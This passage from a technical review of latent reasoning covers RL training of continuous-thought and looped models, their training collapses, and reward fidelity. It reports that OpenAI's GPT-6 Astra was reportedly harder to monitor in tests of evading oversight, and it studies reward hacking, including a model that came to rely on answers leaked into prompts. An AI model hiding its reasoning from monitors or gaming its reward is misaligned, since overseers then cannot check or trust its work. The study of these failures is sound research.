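Their objective differs from GRPO's. GRPO raises the expected reward and can end up concentrating on a single route. Latent Thought Flow trains the model to sample each sequence of thoughts in proportion to its reward, so that a sequence with twice the reward comes up twice as often. The reward is the quality of the answer multiplied by exp(−λT), where T is the number of thoughts and λ the price of each. Since the model may stop after any thought, training can compare neighbouring stopping points. Let Rₜ be the reward for stopping after t thoughts, sₜ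 the probability of stopping there, and q(zₜ₊₁) the density of the next thought. The target is

Rₜ · (1 − sₜ) · q(zₜ₊₁) · sₜ₊₁ = Rₜ₊₁ · sₜ

If one more thought raises the reward, the model has to make that thought more probable or stop less often before it.

When Zou and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters using Latent Thought Flow, it averaged 59.7% accuracy over three benchmarks. With GRPO as the training objective, it averaged 47.5% and used 12.3 thoughts per problem instead of 1.9. An exact density was therefore not enough to make GRPO competitive. However, Latent Thought Flow adds an ordinary loss on the correct answer and can draw on written solutions in early training, so it is not purely reinforcement learning. Its comparison with written reasoning is also weak, because the written baseline scored only 15.7% on GSM8K-Aug with the 1B model, where another team's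 supervised training on written steps reached 49.5%.

These methods either need a mix of words or a special output layer. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, wanted one that works on existing Coconut and CODI models, whose thoughts are plain hidden states. Their method, SLPO, gets its randomness from dropout, which switches off a random tenth of certain values inside the network. To score a thought, the training program repeats the step four times with different dropout, calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the results, and treats them as the parameters of a Gaussian:

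log density = −(d/2) · log(2πσ²) − ‖h − μ‖² / (2σ²)

where d is the length of the vector h. (The π here is the number.) Suppose a thought had only one number and the four passes gave 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The mean is 1.0 and the variance 0.005. If the attempt's own thought was 1.1, the last term is −0.01/0.01 = −1. A positive advantage pulls the mean towards 1.1 and a negative one pushes it away. The Gaussian is a surrogate, a stand-in for the unknown distribution that dropout really produces. SLPO also trains a small output that decides after each thought whether to stop.

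You et al. tested SLPO on Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with three benchmarks each. Pass@8 and pass@16 rose in all twelve cases. The largest gain was in Coconut's pass@8 with Llama on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, which rose from 45.0% to 57.1%. Single-run accuracy without dropout changed much less. CODI's average rose from 54.6% to 55.0% on Llama and from 47.59% to 47.66% on GPT-2. On GPT-2, the number of thoughts also nearly doubled, from 6 to 11.7. SLPO made it more likely that at least one of 8 or 16 attempts would succeed, but did little to improve the single answer a user would normally get.

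Reinforcement learning also moved successive thoughts further apart in every case tested, the reverse of the collapse seen in supervised training. But the thoughts as a group spread over fewer independent directions, so greater distance between neighbours did not mean greater variety overall.

### Attempts that never finish

*Latent-GRPO* (2026) starts from SofT-GRPO's noise and attributes the instability to three causes. The researchers first use supervised training, in a stage called Latent-SFT, to teach the model latent thoughts that are each a mix of the ten most probable tokens. They argue that reinforcement learning alone does not reliably produce latent reasoning in a model that has only learned to write its steps. When they applied plain GRPO to the Latent-SFT model, training consistently collapsed.

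Random exploration can take a thought into a region that the model has not learned to use. The model then often produces incoherent steps and never stops, until the program cuts the attempt off at the length limit and scores it 0. This also changes the advantages of the other attempts. Take a group with two right answers, one wrong answer and one unfinished attempt:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage, all four counted | Advantage, unfinished attempt left out |
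|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Unfinished | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 when all four attempts are counted. Without the unfinished attempt, the mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is √(2/9) ≈ 0.47. Latent-GRPO computes the group's statistics from finished attempts only, as in the last column, and gives unfinished ones an advantage of zero, so an unfinished attempt neither changes the weights directly nor affects the other attempts' advantages.

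Masking unfinished attempts can also remove useful training signal. If three attempts are right and the fourth never finishes, the remaining rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Ordinary GRPO would have given the unfinished attempt an advantage of −1.73 and discouraged whatever led to it. It is unknown whether the masking helps overall, because the ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) cover the other two remedies but not this one.

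SofT-GRPO provides better evidence that unusual thoughts are dangerous. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature τ from 0.1 to 0.25, and also when they stopped excluding the least probable tokens. In both cases the model drifted further from its starting point. They blame inputs outside the space of word embeddings. A weighted average of embeddings cannot leave the region M that they enclose, but it can lie far from every single embedding, and a higher temperature makes this more common. In the example with "180" and "9", the same increase in τ raises the smaller weight from 0.001 to 0.06.

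### Updates in the wrong direction

The next cause lies in the Gumbel density itself. Differentiating −Δ − exp(−Δ) with respect to log p gives 1 − exp(−Δ), since Δ falls by as much as log p rises. Near the start of an update, when ρ is close to 1, the push on each component's log-probability is therefore

A · (1 − e^(−Δ))

For a correct attempt with A = 1 and a component with Δ = −0.5, this is 1 − 1.65 ≈ −0.65, so training lowers the component's log-probability even though the attempt succeeded. If the attempt had failed, with A = −1, the value would be +0.65 and training would raise that log-probability. At the first update Δ equals the noise, and Gumbel noise is negative with probability 1/e, so about 37% of components start with the sign reversed.

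Whether each of these reversals is a mistake is debatable. An attempt that succeeds when noise has reduced the weight of "180" is weak evidence for giving "180" less weight. At the first update, 1 − e^(−Δ) averages to exactly zero over the noise, as an unbiased estimate of the reward's gradient requires. A stronger objection is that the same thought can lead to different updates. The weights yᵢ depend only on differences between noisy scores, so noise of −0.5 on both "180" and "9" gives the same latent thought as noise of +0.5 on both. For a right attempt, the formula lowers both log-probabilities at a rate of 0.65 in the first case and raises them at a rate of 0.39 in the second.

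Latent-GRPO's remedy is one-sided noise. It limits ξ to between −1.5 and 3, then adds 1.5 plus a small positive number, so Δ always starts above zero. For example, noise of −0.5 becomes about 1, and the push becomes 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63 in the direction of the advantage. All components receive the same shift, so their weights in the thought don't change. Later updates on the same batch can raise log p past the recorded score and make Δ negative again, in which case the training program reverses the sign of the gradient.

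*Latent-GRPO* acknowledges that its adjusted formula is no longer an exact probability density and does not make every word in a correct attempt more likely, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose "180" has a probability of 0.6 and a push of 0.2, while "9" has a probability of 0.4 and a push of 0.8. The gradient for the raw score of "180", before the softmax, is 0.2 − 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8) = −0.4, so "180" becomes less likely even though the attempt was correct.

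The ablation supports this part of the diagnosis most clearly. Replacing one-sided noise with two-sided noise made accuracy on the validation problems fall sharply and eventually collapse in both models tested, and made response length harder to control. The experiment cannot show whether the reversed signs or the erratic update sizes caused the harm, because one-sided noise changes both.

### The average of two right steps

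The remaining cause is that several attempts can reach the right answer by different routes. One attempt at the runner's problem may begin with 180 and another with 9. Both earn a positive advantage, so training moves the first latent thought towards both. If (2, 0) represents the first route and (0, 2) the second, their average is (1, 1), which represents neither route.

A written chain does not have this problem because a model that gives "180" and "9" equal probability still writes only one of them, and the next step builds on that one. After training, Latent-GRPO normally runs without noise and has to continue from the mixture of the two.

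The mixture can sometimes be useful. Hao and colleagues hoped that a single thought could hold several routes at once, and a network might learn to keep both routes open from (1, 1). But the reward doesn't guarantee this. Each attempt showed only that its own first thought leads to 540, and the point between the two thoughts may not lead to 540 at all.

The danger is greatest at the first thought, because all attempts share the same question and differ only in what follows. Latent-GRPO therefore updates the first thought using only one of the correct attempts, the one with the highest average log-probability per step under its adjusted formula. If the attempt that starts from 180 averages −1.1 and the one that starts from 9 averages −1.4, only the attempt that starts from 180 updates the first thought. Both still update every later step, where their earlier thoughts already differ. Wrong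 attempts also still update the first thought.

Removing this selection had a milder effect than removing the one-sided noise. On the easier problems the model still improved early, but it gained less and its training was less stable. On the harder problems training became severely unstable much earlier. This fits the diagnosis if, as the researchers believe, the average does more damage on harder problems. The evidence is indirect, because the ablation measures accuracy and not whether the opening thought lay between two routes.

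### Latent-GRPO against written reasoning

The main experiments compare latent and written reasoning with and without reinforcement learning. Llama 3.2 1B faced four sets of grade-school word problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B faced MATH-500, two years of the American competition AIME, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the average length of the reasoning in tokens or latent thoughts:

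| Training | Llama, accuracy | Llama, length | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, supervised | 52.7 | 63 | 29.9 | 4,798 |
| Written steps, then GRPO | 58.0 | 94 | 37.5 | 5,466 |
| Latent-SFT | 50.5 | 20 | 27.0 | 1,309 |
| Latent-SFT, then SofT-GRPO | 50.7 | 20 | 24.4 | 1,491 |
| Latent-SFT, then Latent-GRPO | 58.3 | 21 | 41.7 | 1,649 |

Latent-GRPO gained 7.9 points over its starting model on the easier problems and 14.8 on the harder ones. SofT-GRPO had almost no effect on Llama and made Qwen worse. This contrast is the best evidence that the remedies work when combined.

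On the easier problems, Latent-GRPO beat written reasoning trained with GRPO by only 0.3 points, and the difference varied by dataset. It led by 4.0 points on GSM8K-Aug, the source of its training problems, but trailed by 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of word problems with altered wording. The researchers attribute the SVAMP result to a starting model that was weaker on that set. Latent-GRPO's reasoning on the easier problems was notably short, less than a quarter the length of written reasoning.

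On the harder benchmarks, latent reasoning is 4.3 points more accurate than written reasoning. Most of that advantage comes from mathematics, where it scored 80.4% against 75.2% on MATH-500 and 26.6% against 16.6% on the 2024 AIME. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so ten points correspond to three problems. On GPQA, written reasoning was ahead by 1.6 points. During training, Qwen's written attempts could use up to 8,192 tokens and its latent attempts up to 4,096. Written answers to the 2024 AIME averaged 7,500 tokens, so some may have been cut off if testing used the same limit.

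With noise turned back on, Latent-GRPO solved up to 50.0% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts each, compared with 23.3% for written reasoning with GRPO. However, its accuracy on a single attempt fell. The noise helps a model find a different line of reasoning but can also disrupt its best one.

Stable training does not remove every weakness of latent thoughts. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds to Latent-GRPO a trained switch that selects which parts of the reasoning to compress, and reports 5.6 points more accuracy with 13% fewer tokens. In the paper's own system, compressing arbitrary stretches of reasoning cut the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B from 54.7% to 17.3% on GSM-Hard, whose problems contain large numbers. When the numbers stayed in text, accuracy was 51.8%. Latent thoughts may therefore be poorly suited to storing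 exact figures.

### Collapse when the steps are words

Training on written reasoning can also collapse. In the Llama runs of *Latent-GRPO*, ordinary GRPO learned faster at first and then broke down, while Latent-GRPO remained stable for all 10,000 steps. The cause is unclear, but other researchers have traced similar failures to the software.

Training normally uses one program to generate attempts quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 because 257 is not available and rounds down. Adding 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Such differences pass through many layers and change the probabilities of tokens. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the discrepancy as

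k = π_train(token | text so far) / π_infer(token | text so far)

with the same weights in both. Where k is not 1, the attempts come from a slightly different policy than the one that training updates.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether this mismatch alone can cause collapse. The researchers wrote a generation program, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. They compared it with vLLM, a standard generation program, on the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained with REINFORCE, an older method that makes a single update per batch and has no clipping to hide the effect. With vLLM, reward rose, then fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the score on the 2024 AIME dropped from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached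 0.534.

GRPO did not prevent the problem. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, generating outputs with VeXact kept the training reward at about 0.93. When vLLM generated the outputs and the training program recomputed the old probabilities, the reward fell to almost zero after about 1,665 steps. The same difference in stability appeared with three random seeds. Only the generation software changed, so this is stronger causal evidence than most explanations of latent collapse have, although the experiments cover only mathematics.

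During the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact. SofT-GRPO also has wrong-direction updates, but they come from its noise formula and would occur even with exact arithmetic.

A few tokens can cause most of the harm to training. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several kinds of media, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the generation program but about 0.01 in the training program. For the other tokens in the same sequence, the two probabilities differed by around 0.001. The researchers strictly filtered data with such large mismatches out of the training. In the VeXact study, capping the correction for individual tokens and discarding attempts with a large total mismatch brought training close to the exact version.

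Latent training shares this software problem. SofT-GRPO generates its attempts in one program and updates the model in another. The training program rebuilds each thought from the recorded weights yᵢ, so both programs work with the same inputs, but it still computes its own probabilities, which can differ from those of the generating program. Surrogate densities add a mismatch that exact arithmetic cannot remove. SLPO, for example, samples its thoughts with dropout but scores them as if they came from a Gaussian.

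Unfinished attempts are also a problem for written chains, and the calculation with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 is the same for them. The other difficulties arise because the steps are vectors. A written chain can become incoherent, but each of its inputs is still the embedding of a real token, and each token has a probability without any added noise.

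## Looped models and running longer than in training

A looped model avoids the difficulty of scoring vectors, but its loop is a weak point because the same layers repeatedly process their own output. If one pass enlarges a small error, the next tends to enlarge it further. This can ruin training, as well as the answers of a trained model that runs for more passes than it did in training.

### One factor, many times over

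Geiping and colleagues write one pass through Huginn's core block as

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where e is the question as the input block has encoded it and R is the core block. The simplest version replaces the vectors with single numbers and R with a straight line:

sᵢ = a · sᵢ₋₁ + b

Here b is the contribution of the question. Unless a is 1, there is one value that a pass leaves unchanged, the *fixed point* s* = b / (1 − a). After r passes the distance from it is

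sᵣ − s* = aʳ · (s₀ − s*)

Two runs that start slightly apart also differ by aʳ times their first difference:

| Growth factor a | After 4 passes | After 8 passes | After 64 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 22.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

If each pass multiplies an error by 1.05, the error grows by about half after 8 passes and to about 23 times its original size after 64. With a factor of 0.95, only about 4% of the error remains after 64 passes. The same factor multiplies the gradient on each pass, since dsᵣ/ds₀ = aʳ, so a loop that amplifies errors also amplifies its gradients. A factor of 0.95 would also shrink the question's contribution by about 96% over 64 passes if the question entered only through s₀. Huginn therefore receives e again on every pass.

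Real models depart from the straight line in several ways. Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers for each token, and an error can grow in one direction while it vanishes in another. The factor also changes with the state, and normalisation layers, which rescale vectors to a standard size, keep the state from growing without limit. A curve that flattens has a similar effect:

sᵢ = tanh(1.05 · sᵢ₋₁)

Near zero, this grows by 5% a pass, like the straight line. But a starting value of 0.01 settles at about 0.37, because errors around that point shrink by about 9% a pass. A starting value of −0.01 settles at about −0.37. The gap between the two grows 37-fold and then stops growing, so a tiny error can decide the result even when the values stay bounded.

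A state with many dimensions can also keep moving without growing. Geiping and colleagues plotted Huginn's states for a few example texts and found that many tokens settled at a fixed point. Others orbited, such as the number 3 in a word problem, and a few drifted steadily in one direction, which the researchers think the model could use to count passes. Different random starting states led to the same kinds of path.

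### Huginn's two failed runs

On small test models, every arrangement of the normalisation layers worked about equally well, but training the large model failed twice. In the first attempt, the loss soon stopped improving and the hidden states of all the tokens in a text became almost perfectly correlated, which is another form of latent collapse. Each pass mixes information between positions, and the repeated passes had mixed it until the model produced the same state at every position.

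In their second attempt, Geiping and colleagues rescaled the word embeddings, moved the normalisation layers, and combined the question with the state through a learned matrix instead of adding them. The states recovered after about 150 training steps. But the model predicted text equally well with 1 pass and with 32, because it had learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, which corresponds to a = 0 in the linear picture.

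The third attempt put normalisation layers before and after each part of the block and used a peak learning rate of 0.00004, a tenth of the rate in the first attempt. (The paper's list of settings gives 0.0005 instead.) This attempt ran for another 750 billion tokens without notable loss spikes. Several settings changed between attempts and each combination ran only once, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

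Huginn's training also varied the number of passes at random, with an average of 32 and occasionally many more, so that the model would not depend on one particular number. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues sent corrections back through only the last eight passes. This also limits compounding. If each pass multiplies the signal by 1.05, the signal can grow by half at most, however long the loop. The finished model did use its loop, scoring 34.8% on GSM8K with written steps after 32 passes and 0% after one. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* reports that when the prompt suppressed the written steps, extra passes did not make up for them.

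### Ouro and the cut to four passes

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight passes through a stack of 24 layers, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so they cut the number of passes to four after the first 3 trillion tokens. They suspect that small disturbances compound from pass to pass. For example, if each pass multiplied a disturbance by 1.5, eight passes would multiply it by about 26 and four by about 5. They also increased the batch size from 4 to 8 million tokens, which gives steadier gradients, and used lower learning rates than an ordinary model of the same size would need. Because these changes overlapped, the run fits their explanation but does not show how much cutting the passes helped.

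Ouro also learns when to stop. After pass t, a small output called the exit gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping there. With gates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the probabilities of stopping at passes one to four are 0.1, 0.27, 0.315 and 0.315, since the last pass takes whatever is left. The model makes a prediction after every pass, with loss Lₜ, and training minimises

Σₜ p(t) · Lₜ − β · H(p)

where p(t) is the probability of stopping at pass t and H(p), the entropy, measures how evenly these probabilities are spread. Without the second term, the gate would drift towards always using the last pass. Later passes predict better, so the gate favours them, and they then receive more training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues halved β from 0.1 to 0.05 when they cut the passes, partly because the spreading term pulled against the main objective. In use, the model stops as soon as the cumulative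 probability crosses a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 means stopping at the third pass.

This gate is central to the Ouro team's explanation of why reinforcement learning brought no significant gain. They applied GRPO and a related method, DAPO, after supervised training on about 8.3 million examples. Fast text-generation programs use the same path through the network for every token, whereas Ouro's depth varies. In one attempt, the team generated text with all four passes, then worked out where the gate would have stopped for each token and computed the loss only up to that pass. This meant the depth used to generate text differed from the depth used for the updates, and the model did not improve.

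In another attempt, Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of passes at four for both generation and updates. Training went normally, but the model still did not surpass its starting point, so variable depth cannot fully explain the lack of improvement. They suggest that models this small have little left to gain from reinforcement learning after so much supervised training, which is plausible but untested. The experiment also did not test hidden reasoning alone, because the fine-tuned Ouro models write long chains of thought as well.

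### Longer loops in 2026

In most transformers, a layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. In the linear case, each pass adds c times the state, which multiplies it by 1 + c. With c = 0.05, 64 passes multiply the state by about 23. With c = 1/64, they multiply it by about 2.7, and if c = 1/N, the growth over N passes stays below a factor of 2.72 for any N. *Loop-μP* (2026) develops scaling rules for these additions so that researchers can increase the number of passes much as they now increase a model's width or depth.

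Other groups changed the architecture. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) finds that in failing runs, gradients oscillate early in training and the hidden state grows out of control. Its redesign spreads the looped signal over several layers and feeds it in through attention. The redesigned models trained stably with up to 12 passes, while the comparison models' loss jumped. *LT2* (2026) reports that stability depends on the type of attention inside the loop. RetNet, an alternative to standard attention, diverged, while hybrids of two types of attention had smaller and smoother gradients than standard attention alone.

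*Parcae* (2026) draws a separate number of passes for each text in a training batch, whereas Huginn's training drew one number for the whole batch to keep its processors synchronised. Drawing a number for each text gives every update a better sample of short and long loops, and it reduced loss spikes.

Even if a looped model trains stably, its performance may not justify the extra computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that most concurrent studies found looped models performed worse than ordinary ones given the same amount of computation. It also notes that the main results for Huginn and Ouro come from comparisons with published models trained on other data. Geiping and colleagues did train a version of Huginn without the loop on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 1.8% on GSM8K, against 9.0% for the looped model, but it ran the core block only once per token and so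 used far less computation.

### Overthinking

Part of the appeal of looping is that an experimenter can give a trained model more passes on a hard or long problem without training it again. *Overthinking* is a fall in accuracy when a model runs more passes than in training. (Continuous-thought models can suffer from it too: one trained on six latent steps lost accuracy when run with 64.)

Zhu and colleagues used four passes in Ouro's final training, then tested it with one to eight. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Thinking" marks the versions fine-tuned to write long solutions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and OlympiadBench is a set of competition problems in mathematics and science.

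| Model and test | 1 pass | 3 passes | 4 passes (as trained) | 6 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6B base, MMLU | 51.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

The base model lost little, while the larger Thinking model lost almost half its accuracy on OlympiadBench. Answer length may explain part of the difference. A multiple-choice answer takes one token, but a written solution can take thousands, and each token can introduce an error. If the extra passes caused a fatal error in one token in 10,000, a 5,000-token solution would avoid such errors with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. Answer length does not explain why the smaller Thinking model, which also writes long solutions, lost only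 five points.

Ouro's training had started with eight passes, so that number was not entirely new to the model either. Later training with four must have undone any earlier adaptation to longer loops. Huginn was trained with random pass counts, which should guard against specialising in one count. *Parcae*, whose models were also trained with varying counts, found that the benefit of extra passes levelled off.

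### Averaging the answer over the passes

*Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) traces part of the problem to how a model reads out its answer. The paper studies equilibrium reasoners (EqR), small looped networks that solve a maze or a Sudoku by updating a hidden state for the whole grid. On one maze, the state cycled and the answer alternated between right and wrong, so whether the network had solved the maze depended on when the experimenter stopped it.

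Their method, ImR, keeps the architecture and averages the output over the passes:

ẑ = (1/T) · Σₜ g(sₜ)

Here g(sₜ) is the set of scores that the output layer computes from the state after pass t. Suppose that for one maze cell the score for "on the path" minus the score for "off the path" alternates between +3 and −1. An answer read from the last pass alone changes with each additional pass, but the average difference over all passes approaches +1, so an answer read from the average stays "on the path".

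The name refers to a distribution of states that another pass leaves unchanged. If a state alternates between two points, it spends half its time at each. Another pass swaps the points, but the distribution is still split evenly between them. At a fixed point, the distribution contains only one state, so the usual way of reading a settled answer is a special case of ImR.

The average can also be reliably wrong, as when the scores alternate between +1 and −3. Some of the added steadiness is automatic, too, because at pass 512 the newest output makes up only 1/512 of the average. Accuracy is therefore a better test than steadiness. Inui and colleagues ran the mazes for 512 passes and the Sudokus for 1,024, and counted a grid as solved only if every cell was right:

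| Model | Mazes solved (%) | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EqR, answer from the last pass | 89.4 | 96.2 |
| EqR with averaging, only the output layer retrained | 91.6 | 95.4 |
| ImR, whole network trained with averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 |

Retraining the output layer alone made the Sudoku results slightly worse. On about 80% of the puzzles where the state kept moving, the model now gave the same wrong answer throughout the last 64 passes. Training the whole network with averaging avoided this, presumably because the loop could learn movements whose average gives the right answer.

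EqR's scores in the table come from a single released model, while ImR's are averages over three seeds. Inui and colleagues also trained both kinds of model with a slightly smaller state and three seeds each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% with EqR to 99.0% with ImR on mazes, and from 96.2% to 99.0% on Sudoku. EqR's maze results had a standard deviation of 20.9 points between seeds, which means that much of ImR's gain on mazes came from avoiding bad runs. All these networks have between 0.26 million and 5 million parameters and fill in a grid all at once. A language model would have to average its output for every token it writes, and each token would then affect the next.

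### Settling at a fixed point

Another approach is to train the model so that its state converges to a fixed point. If every pass shrinks the distance to that point, extra passes only bring the state closer. If each pass multiplies the distance by 0.95, for example, about 4% of the initial distance remains after 64 passes and 0.14% after 128, so the answer soon stops changing. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) trains small looped models on this principle and ends the loop once the state has settled. It scales down what each layer and each pass add, and includes a correction that limits oscillation around the fixed point. Its 7-million-parameter models did better than others of that size on Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

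Small movements can be a misleading signal to stop. If each pass moves the state 0.95 times as far as the one before, a state that moved by 0.01 on the last pass still has 0.19 to go. Even so, simple stopping rules have worked fairly well on language models that weren't specially trained for them. Huginn scored 5.56 on the conversation test MT-Bench when it stopped as soon as a pass barely changed its word probabilities, against 5.63 without early stopping. When Ouro stopped once its hidden state barely moved, its MMLU score was within one or two points of its score with the best learned gate.

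A settled answer can still be wrong. In the released EqR model, 98.5% of mazes with a settled state had a stable, correct answer, compared with 16.3% of those where the state kept moving. Settling may have produced the correct answers, or hard mazes may have caused both the movement and the errors. The state does not have to settle for the answer to be stable and correct. In the ImR models with the smaller state, it kept moving on about half of the puzzles, with large differences between seeds, yet more than 97% of the answers on those puzzles were stable and correct.

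Forcing a loop to settle also restricts what it can compute, because a state that counts passes or follows an orbit has to keep changing. Inui and colleagues add that the usual penalty for encouraging convergence can narrow the range of available models without guaranteeing that they converge.

### GPT-6 Astra

The largest looped model so far may be a commercial one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. The claim came from one unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny the looping, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail.

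Astra's architecture has still not been clearly confirmed. On 3 September Fortune reported that Pachocki had said OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, but that does not show how Astra is built. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, published on 9 September, still treats the architecture as rumour.

Depth here means the number of layers the computation goes through before the model emits a token. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, for a depth of eight. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's depth. If it were 120 layers, the figure the blog uses for illustration, Astra's could be up to 240.

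The number of passes is a poor guide to depth. Huginn's 32 passes through four layers, plus its input and output blocks, give a depth of 132, while the larger Ouro model reaches 192 with four passes through 48 layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four passes, based on Pachocki's statement.

Greater depth allows more hidden reasoning between written tokens. If a problem needs 1,000 layers of sequential calculation, a model with 120 layers has to write at least eight intermediate tokens, and one with 240 layers at least four. A shallow loop can therefore shorten a long written chain but not replace it. This calculation does not show how readable the remaining text would be. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI admitted Astra was harder to monitor in tests of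 whether it could evade oversight, although it still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. That difficulty is consistent with limited depth. Looping may not be why Astra was harder to monitor, because, as Raschka notes, a larger model without loops might also write fewer intermediate steps.

If the report is right, Astra shows that a company can train and sell a very large model with a shallow loop. This is weak evidence about long loops, because a growth factor of 1.05 per pass compounds to only about 1.2 over four passes. The choice of a shallow loop also doesn't show that deeper ones fail, since cost alone could explain it. With a fixed budget, using more passes per token leaves fewer tokens for the written chain. Extra passes also bring diminishing returns. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of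 depth, which means that going from 8 to 16 passes brings the same gain as going from 4 to 8 but takes twice as many extra passes.

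## What a reward for the right answer fails to measure

Stable training can still teach a model to reason badly. Whether the reasoning improves along with the reward depends on *reward fidelity*, which is how closely the reward used in training tracks the quality it stands for. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, describe the mismatch with two functions. The proxy reward R̂ is the one that training uses, and the true reward R is the one its designers would use if they could compute it. For a maths problem, R̂ checks the final answer, while R also requires complete and sound working. If both are either 0 or 1, a simple measure of fidelity is the share of rewarded attempts that deserved their reward:

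P(R = 1 | R̂ = 1)

This measure misses the opposite mistake, where good work earns nothing.

### Three gaps between reward and goal

A checker can score the answer itself incorrectly. Wang, Joshi and colleagues built a checker that accepted either the right answer or any negative number. One problem asked how many ways seven books could be arranged on a shelf under certain conditions. The right answer was 48, but a model whose working came to 115,200 put a minus sign in front and received full reward. Accidental flaws are usually less obvious. For example, a set of software tests may miss a case, or a checker may reject "540 metres" because it accepts only "540".

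In other cases the checker is right to accept the answer, but the model reached it by a faulty method, as when it multiplies all the numbers in the runner's problem. A model can also guess, or copy an answer that has leaked into the question.

The reward can also omit something that matters. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) cites experiments in which training on answers alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of responses that met all of the user's other requirements, such as length or format, fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Similarly, a reward in chess can make a model's moves legal more often while the moves get worse.

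Xu treats unsound reasoning as another omission, because the reward leaves out the quality of the steps. That is formally correct, but unsound reasoning is harder to notice than excessive length, because a right answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound.

### Low fidelity without hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model exploits a reward's low fidelity, raising the training reward without improving the quality it stands for. A reward can have low fidelity without being hacked. A checker that accepts any negative number is flawed even if the model never writes a wrong negative answer, though the flaw then does no harm. A checker that sometimes rejects right answers also has low fidelity, but it may offer nothing to exploit.

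Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems whose correct answers appeared in the prompt, disguised as problem numbers. They counted a response as truly correct only if the model also answered correctly when the problem number was wrong. True accuracy was 30.5% after 10 training steps and fell to 5.7% with further training, while accuracy with the leaked answers rose from 42.0% to 67.9%. The reward had the same flaw throughout, but the model had come to rely on it. The same model trained on problems without leaked answers reached 48.4%.

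The 5.7% figure may understate what the hacking model could solve unaided, because a misleading number is a harder test than no number. The figure is still strong evidence that training changed how the model found its answers.

### Guessing on four options

Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. If its sound reasoning always succeeds, its average reward is

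0.4 + 0.6 × ¼ = 0.55

Of the 55 attempts in every 100 that earn a reward, 15 are lucky guesses, or about 27%. The share depends strongly on how good the model already is:

| Questions answered by sound reasoning | Attempts that earn a reward | Share of rewarded attempts that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5% | 69% |
| 40% | 55% | 27% |
| 80% | 85% | 6% |

Reward fidelity is lowest on hard questions, where the model has the most to learn. It also depends on the form of the answer. A blind guess at a number such as 540 almost never succeeds, so guessing rarely distorts the reward on word problems with numerical answers.

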